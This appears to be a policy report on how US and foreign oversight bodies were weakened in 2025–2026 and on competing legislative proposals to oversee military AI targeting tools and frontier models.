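Vacancies were enough to bring this about, so President Trump did not have to dismiss anyone. The Board has not had all five members since 2017, and it had already lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, under President Biden. Each appointment needs a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, a process that took more than a year for each of the last two members. A new member's five-year term starts when the previous term ends, even if the seat is empty.

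Congress made the problem worse in the same 2019 law that protected the Board's access. The law barred members from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum, and that exception no longer applied once the quorum was lost. Congress wanted to remove members who could not work together. A 2018 assessment had blamed much of the agency's poor morale on their feuds, and in 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, had privately proposed that the White House abolish the agency.

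The Board's staff kept inspecting NNSA's contractors, who continued running nuclear operations while most of the agency's federal employees were furloughed during a government shutdown, according to another letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026). Before leaving in October 2025, the acting chairman also gave senior staff the power to demand reports from the Energy Department, which formally preserved one binding power, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40* notes. By April 2026, the Energy Department had left seven requirements and promised safety measures unanswered. Some of its officials blamed the Board's lack of a quorum, although energy officials had told GAO the previous year that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it.

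### Intelligence review bodies

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Its members had read classified files and examined the cases that the government presented as successes. They found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and a majority concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

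Few overseers have had as clear an effect on a secret programme as the Privacy Board, but it began its review only after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme in June 2013. The board had the clearances to look earlier, but it had only just gained a full-time chair, and its members needed the leak, or at least the resulting outcry, to make the programme their top priority.

Three foreign bodies look at intelligence agencies more routinely:

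- The CTIVD in the Netherlands can search the services' files and systems itself.
- Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review national security work in any federal department. It can see classified and legally privileged material, but not cabinet secrets.
- Norway's EOS Committee, whose members parliament elects, regularly inspects the intelligence and security services and searches their computer systems. Some of the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive information, such as the identities of sources, is outside its normal right of access.

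Their published work on automated systems is useful but limited. In 2022 the CTIVD examined automated tools that Dutch services used to search public sources. Some of these tools also searched large collections of leaked personal data, and the CTIVD found that the law did not contain enough safeguards for tools this powerful. NSIRA reviewed how Canada's border agency picks out air passengers for closer checks, partly with software that compares their data with risk scenarios. It checked the evidence for the scenarios and found that the agency often couldn't adequately justify them, which created a risk of discrimination. The agency's records were also too thin to verify that every decision had followed the law.

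The border agency's software mostly followed rules written by people. A machine-learning model would be harder to review because it may have no written scenario to compare with the evidence. In early 2026 NSIRA began a broader review of how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI. None of these bodies appears to have published an audit of an AI tool that selects military targets.

American inspectors general have also started to look at AI. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI struggled to find out whether the commercial products it bought contained AI. An inspector who relied on the FBI's own list of AI systems would therefore miss some.

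### The dismissals of 2025

On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they refused, it fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. One Republican, Beth Williams, stayed on. Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) describes her workload as limited and "sub-quorum".

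LeBlanc and Felten sued. A judge ruled in May that the dismissals were illegal, but in July an appeals court put that ruling on hold (D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's decision ended removal protections at independent agencies.

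The government had a plausible legal argument in the Privacy Board case. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) quotes its point that the statute contains no clear protection against removal. Another argument is that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if the president controls it. That supports replacing overseers, even with more sympathetic ones, but not leaving their seats empty.

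LeBlanc told Just Security that the dismissals could also affect business with Europe. The agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relies substantially on the Privacy Board's independent reports.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could then give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The law could delay a dismissal and make it more embarrassing, but not prevent it.

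Their offices survived, and the Department of Energy's published 27 audit and inspection reports between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In December 2025 the Department of Defense's office, then under an acting head, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken Department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. A captured office would be unlikely to publish that finding. But the investigation followed a public scandal and a request from senators. Staff may be less willing to start a sensitive inquiry on their own if the president can dismiss their boss at any time, and there would be no record of the inquiries they didn't start.

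Funding is another weak point. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general, taking the website that hosts many of their reports offline for several weeks.

### Oversight powers across democracies

In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi compares democracies to test whether stronger oversight makes a country less safe, which American cases can't show. He measures whether legislatures can investigate national security matters, whether freedom of information laws cover them, and how well the law protects the press. Democracies with stronger oversight by these measures tended to do better in international disputes and to have more public support for their security policies.

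Colaresi argues that citizens can't tell whether a government is using secrecy to protect them or to hide its mistakes, so they have more reason to support secret policies now if they expect someone to uncover the truth later. This explanation is plausible, and the results count against the view that oversight usually weakens a country against its rivals.

The comparison can't establish that oversight caused the success. Countries with strong oversight may also have richer economies, better allies or more competent officials, and a government that expects its policies to succeed has less to fear from investigators. The study measures formal powers, which can differ greatly from practice. The Safety Board had the same right of access in July 2026 as a year earlier, when officials had refused it nothing. Colaresi also studied legislatures, information laws and the press rather than expert inspectors.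 Winning a dispute also doesn't rule out killing many civilians by mistake.

### Which protections held

In the American cases of 2025 and 2026, career staff proved harder to stop than their leaders. The Safety Board's engineers kept working after the board lost members, and the inspectors general's auditors kept working after their offices lost their heads. This was probably as much because the staff weren't targeted as because of any legal protection, since Hegseth removed most of the civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational test office within months. An inspectorate is safer if its staff can use its main powers without a quorum.

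Limits on dismissal failed in every American case. Dividing power among several members was supposed to protect the two boards from any one person, but it also let a few vacancies disable them. A rule that let members stay until their successors arrived would have prevented the Safety Board's collapse, though it would also have kept some bad members longer.

The Safety Board's duty to tell Congress when it is refused access held up best. The Board can report refusals without a quorum or the Energy Department's cooperation, and this duty is the main reason outsiders know about them in such detail. The right of access lasted only while officials respected it or Congress was ready to defend it, and the Board cannot fine an official who withholds a file.

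The Dutch, Canadian and Norwegian bodies have not faced similar attacks, so their records are weak evidence of how well they would withstand one. Parliament chooses the members of the Norwegian committee, which should make it harder for a prime minister to empty the seats. The committee also has a remedy that the American boards lack: if it believes that the foreign intelligence service is unlawfully collecting communications in bulk from cross-border cables, it can ask the Oslo District Court to order the service to stop and delete the data.

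## Proposals to match oversight of AI to its stakes

No American review body has a power like the Norwegian committee's over a tool that ranks military targets. Scholars and members of Congress have proposed several remedies. Some would give outsiders information about military AI but no power to stop it. Others would let officials block a company's model but might not cover how an army uses it.

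To see how the proposals differ, suppose a company sells a model to the Department of Defense, and a contractor adapts it to rank strike targets abroad on a classified network. Officers approve each strike. Every month the contractor retrains the model on new intelligence and replaces the old version.

### The covert action law as a template

In her Just Security essay, Deeks suggests that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. That law, whose present form dates from 1991, covers operations meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Before an operation begins, the president must sign a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the decision and produce the finding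 within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an operation retroactively or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute.

The president normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The president must also report significant changes to an operation. The committees can demand information and object, but they can't veto an operation. Congress as a whole can refuse to fund one, as it did in 1976 with covert aid to fighters in Angola.

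Congress tightened the law after the Iran-Contra affair. President Reagan had approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986 without telling the committees, and most members learned of the sales from the press that November.

The existing law would not cover the targeting tool, because it excludes traditional military activities. Under a law for AI closely modeled on it, the president or the Defense Secretary would sign a finding before the tool's first use and send it to the committees. The monthly updates are harder to cover. Requiring a notice for each would mean twelve a year for a single tool. If the Department had to report only significant changes, it would decide which changes were significant. Congress could narrow that discretion by requiring a notice whenever a new version made more mistakes than the old one on a fixed test.

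If Congress can't agree on a framework, Deeks would settle for a requirement to report on national security AI. The Defense Department already has to tell the armed services committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and an interagency review of high-risk AI tools, similar to the review Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. A president could start that review without Congress, but a successor could end it just as easily, as happened to the 2024 framework.

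### A vote before use

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a much stronger check. Congress would designate sensitive government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a report on the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and what later changes are allowed. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. Officials and vendors who wilfully used an unapproved system would face penalties. Agencies could still develop and test such systems without a vote.

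O'Keefe compares this to how the Senate confirms senior officials. The Senate doesn't confirm every civil servant, partly because one bad employee can do only limited harm and the others may refuse an illegal order. An AI system that did the work of a whole department would remove that protection, so its design might matter as much as who heads the department. O'Keefe also thinks legislators can judge a particular system more easily than they can write rules for every situation it might face.

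Under O'Keefe's default ban, gridlock in Congress would keep new AI tools out of use. Today, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to ban a tool over the president's veto. Under the plan, the president would need a majority in each chamber to start using one, and in practice usually 60 votes in the Senate. This makes the plan the strongest of the current proposals and the most likely to keep useful tools out of service.

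O'Keefe's proposal would probably miss the targeting tool, however. His candidate uses are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States, which he chose because abuse there could threaten the constitutional order. They do not include strikes abroad, although these are harder to undo than a prosecution. Even if Congress added such strikes, O'Keefe would exempt "narrow" AI, and the Department could argue that a model that only ranks targets is narrow.

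If the plan covered the tool, Congress would not have to vote every month. The approval could allow changes such as security fixes and forbid adapting the software to riskier uses. Retraining falls between these categories because the tool's purpose stays the same while its rankings may change greatly. The approval would have to specify how much change is acceptable and who measures it.

### Logs, automatic alerts and audits

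Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* addresses the problem that suppliers can't police government use, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would search for suspicious behaviour and alert a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. The paper also proposes making it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit classified AI.

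Monthly updates cause little trouble for this approach because a log can record which version produced each ranking. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, an auditor could consult the log instead of relying on officers' memories. But neither the logs nor the alerts would stop a strike, and a committee that received an alert would still have to persuade the Department to act.

Forethought argues that AI is in principle more auditable than people because models write out their reasoning and create records automatically. This is true of many language models, though their written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. A model that only produces a score for each building would leave auditors less to read.

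Forethought also suggests limiting use directly by capping the amount of autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise some uses, and restricting weapons to certain areas. These rules are mainly meant to prevent a leader from turning the armed forces on domestic opponents. Requiring two officers to approve a target could also apply abroad, but it would add little if both relied on the same ranking and had no time to question it.

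Forethought recommends putting such rules in the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress passes few other laws.

### The Senate's defence bill

The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive.

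The bill would also explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Department's operational test office would check whether systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

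The committee urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it was not trying to keep AI out of the armed forces. The Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats.

These rules would probably apply to the targeting tool, since they mention target selection and cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The House committee's version covers the tool more clearly because it would extend the Department's directive to mission planning and target selection. A final law could combine that scope with the Senate's requirement to keep records.

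The Department would still do most of the review itself. The test office is its most independent reviewer, but the Department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds in the same year that the committee gave the office more work.

The bill has stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. The House also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they didn't have the votes to pass (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The Senate's version had still passed only its committee in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027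 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

No final law seems to have been publicly reported. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades, often in December, so this one may yet pass. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

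### Evaluators inside AI companies

Three other bills concern the companies that develop frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July bill, which required independent audits and incident reports and gave larger developers heavier duties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version does not override those laws, and it sets no binding federal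 safety standards. It lacks the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to test the models.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

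The evaluators could check the information that state laws let companies summarize themselves. Like resident inspectors at nuclear reactors, they might come to share the concerns of the people they work beside. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk but would worry companies that want to keep their methods from competitors.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her co-sponsors are Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and have yet to introduce it. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would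 take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, during which the targeting tool would go through 18 versions.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, a lighter alternative drafted by the AI company Anthropic leaked in October, and it would let the government block a model only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

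All three frontier bills place duties on developers. Developers might catch a flaw in their original model, but the contractor adapts and retrains the tool afterwards, on a network that the developer's evaluators may have no right to enter. If the Department built its tool from a freely downloadable foreign model, there might be no American developer to inspect. The Commerce Secretary is independent of AI companies, but works for the same president as the Defense Secretary and might hesitate to block a model that the armed forces wanted.

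Another bill, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. On military networks, this could conflict with NSPM-11's rule against remote control by suppliers. Congress could reconcile the two by giving a government body outside the Department control of the kill switch on classified networks.

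### The targeting tool under each proposal

| Proposal | Would it reach the tool? | When? | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework statute | Yes, if Congress lists targeting as high-risk | Before first use and after significant changes | Through notices and follow-up questions | Only with new staff | Yes | Only through funding or a new law |
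| Protected Use Cases | Only if Congress adds strikes abroad | Before first use and before unapproved changes | Yes | Yes, through a new office | Yes | Yes |
| Forethought's logs and audits | Yes | Continuously, once use begins | Yes | Partly, through GAO | Yes | No |
| Senate defence bill | Probably | Before fielding and after failures | Yes, for the Department's reviewers | Yes, if the test office has enough staff | Limited | Yes, but within the Department |
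| FRONTIER Act | At most, the company's original model | When verifiers assess that model | To the company's model | Yes | Yes, if the company doesn't control its verifiers | Over the company's model |
| MONITOR Act | At most, the company's original model | Before the company releases it | To the company's model | Yes | Yes, if the company doesn't control its verifiers | Over the company's model |
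| SAFE AI Act | At most, the company's original model | Before the company uses or releases it | To the company's model | Yes | From the company, but not from the president | Over the company's model |

Only O'Keefe's plan would supply all four parts of oversight for the tool itself, but it does not currently include strikes abroad. The proposals could also work together. For instance, the Senate bill would create records, and Forethought's ideas would let outsiders search them.

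### Delay, leaks and the shortage of experts

Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules could slow AI adoption, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. Delay can also endanger civilians, because an old version of a targeting tool may contain outdated information about what a building is used for.

The delay depends on how many updates need review. With monthly updates and no review, the version in use would be 15 days old on average. A two-week review of every update would raise that to 29 days. If only two updates a year were important enough to review, the average would be about 17 days. An emergency exception like the one in the covert action law would reduce the delay further, though an army at war might use it for every update.

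Leaks are a stronger objection to some of these proposals than to others. A searchable log of every target that American forces considered would be extremely valuable to an enemy. Reviewers could work on the Department's own network and take no copies, but more people would still see the material. Under the covert action law, only eight congressional leaders need to be told about the most sensitive cases. That limit would work badly for AI because party leaders have little time and rarely know how to interpret a model's test results.

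All the proposals need people who understand AI, and those that would cover the targeting tool also need people with clearances. O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff and secure computers, so that Congress need not depend on executive-branch experts to review executive-branch systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring assessment before release is only as strong as the agency that administers it. It adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing, since there are only about five frontier developers. SAFE AI's 18-month delay looks more reasonable because the government would have to hire and train its evaluators.

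The administration is relying on private auditors for now. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Legislators who approve without scrutiny

Zegart's interviews about the House Intelligence Committee suggest that members of Congress may not read what the executive sends them. A busy legislator could approve a targeting tool because party leaders supported it, or reject it because the other party's president had proposed it. O'Keefe admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and might damage the government's ability to function.

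He proposes giving each party its own experts inside the new research office, along with some shared nonpartisan staff. The minority's experts would then have access and a reason to look for faults. A required vote would also make it harder for members to avoid responsibility by staying uninformed. These are good reasons to expect some scrutiny, but they don't guarantee it for a foreign targeting tool, which few voters will hear about.

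The incentives for oversight may soon improve. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A Congress that opposes the president has more reason to look for mistakes, but also more reason to block systems that work.

### The President's constitutional powers

Presidents can object that the Constitution makes them commander in chief, so Congress may not decide which tools they use in a war. The present covert action law took effect under President George H. W. Bush, who maintained that the Constitution let him delay notifying Congress in rare cases.

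But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses specified the number of troops and their daily rations. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. A law on which AI systems the Department may field therefore seems fairly safe from constitutional challenge, but a law requiring legislators to approve individual targets would be much more vulnerable, because choosing targets is closer to the president's role as commander in chief.

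Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress cannot give one chamber or a committee a veto over executive action. O'Keefe's plan avoids this problem because each approval would be an ordinary law. Enforcement would be harder because courts often avoid disputes between the other two branches about war, so Congress might have to defend its rules by withholding money.

### Approval of a bad use

Congressional approval could make a bad use of an AI tool look respectable. After a mistaken strike, the Department could say that Congress had examined the tool, even if members had seen only its average accuracy and never asked how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. Officers might also question an approved tool less. Later administrations could also use an approval for purposes Congress had not considered. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's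 attacks, and later presidents relied on the same law to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

O'Keefe would have approvals expire, require regular reports and, for the riskiest systems, cancel an approval automatically if the executive broke its conditions. If an approval lasted a year, the Department would have to return to Congress with evidence of how the tool had performed. Congress could also state that an approval is no defence to a violation of the law of war. An approval could still give false reassurance, but the Department can already use a targeting tool without asking Congress, and officers may already trust it too much.
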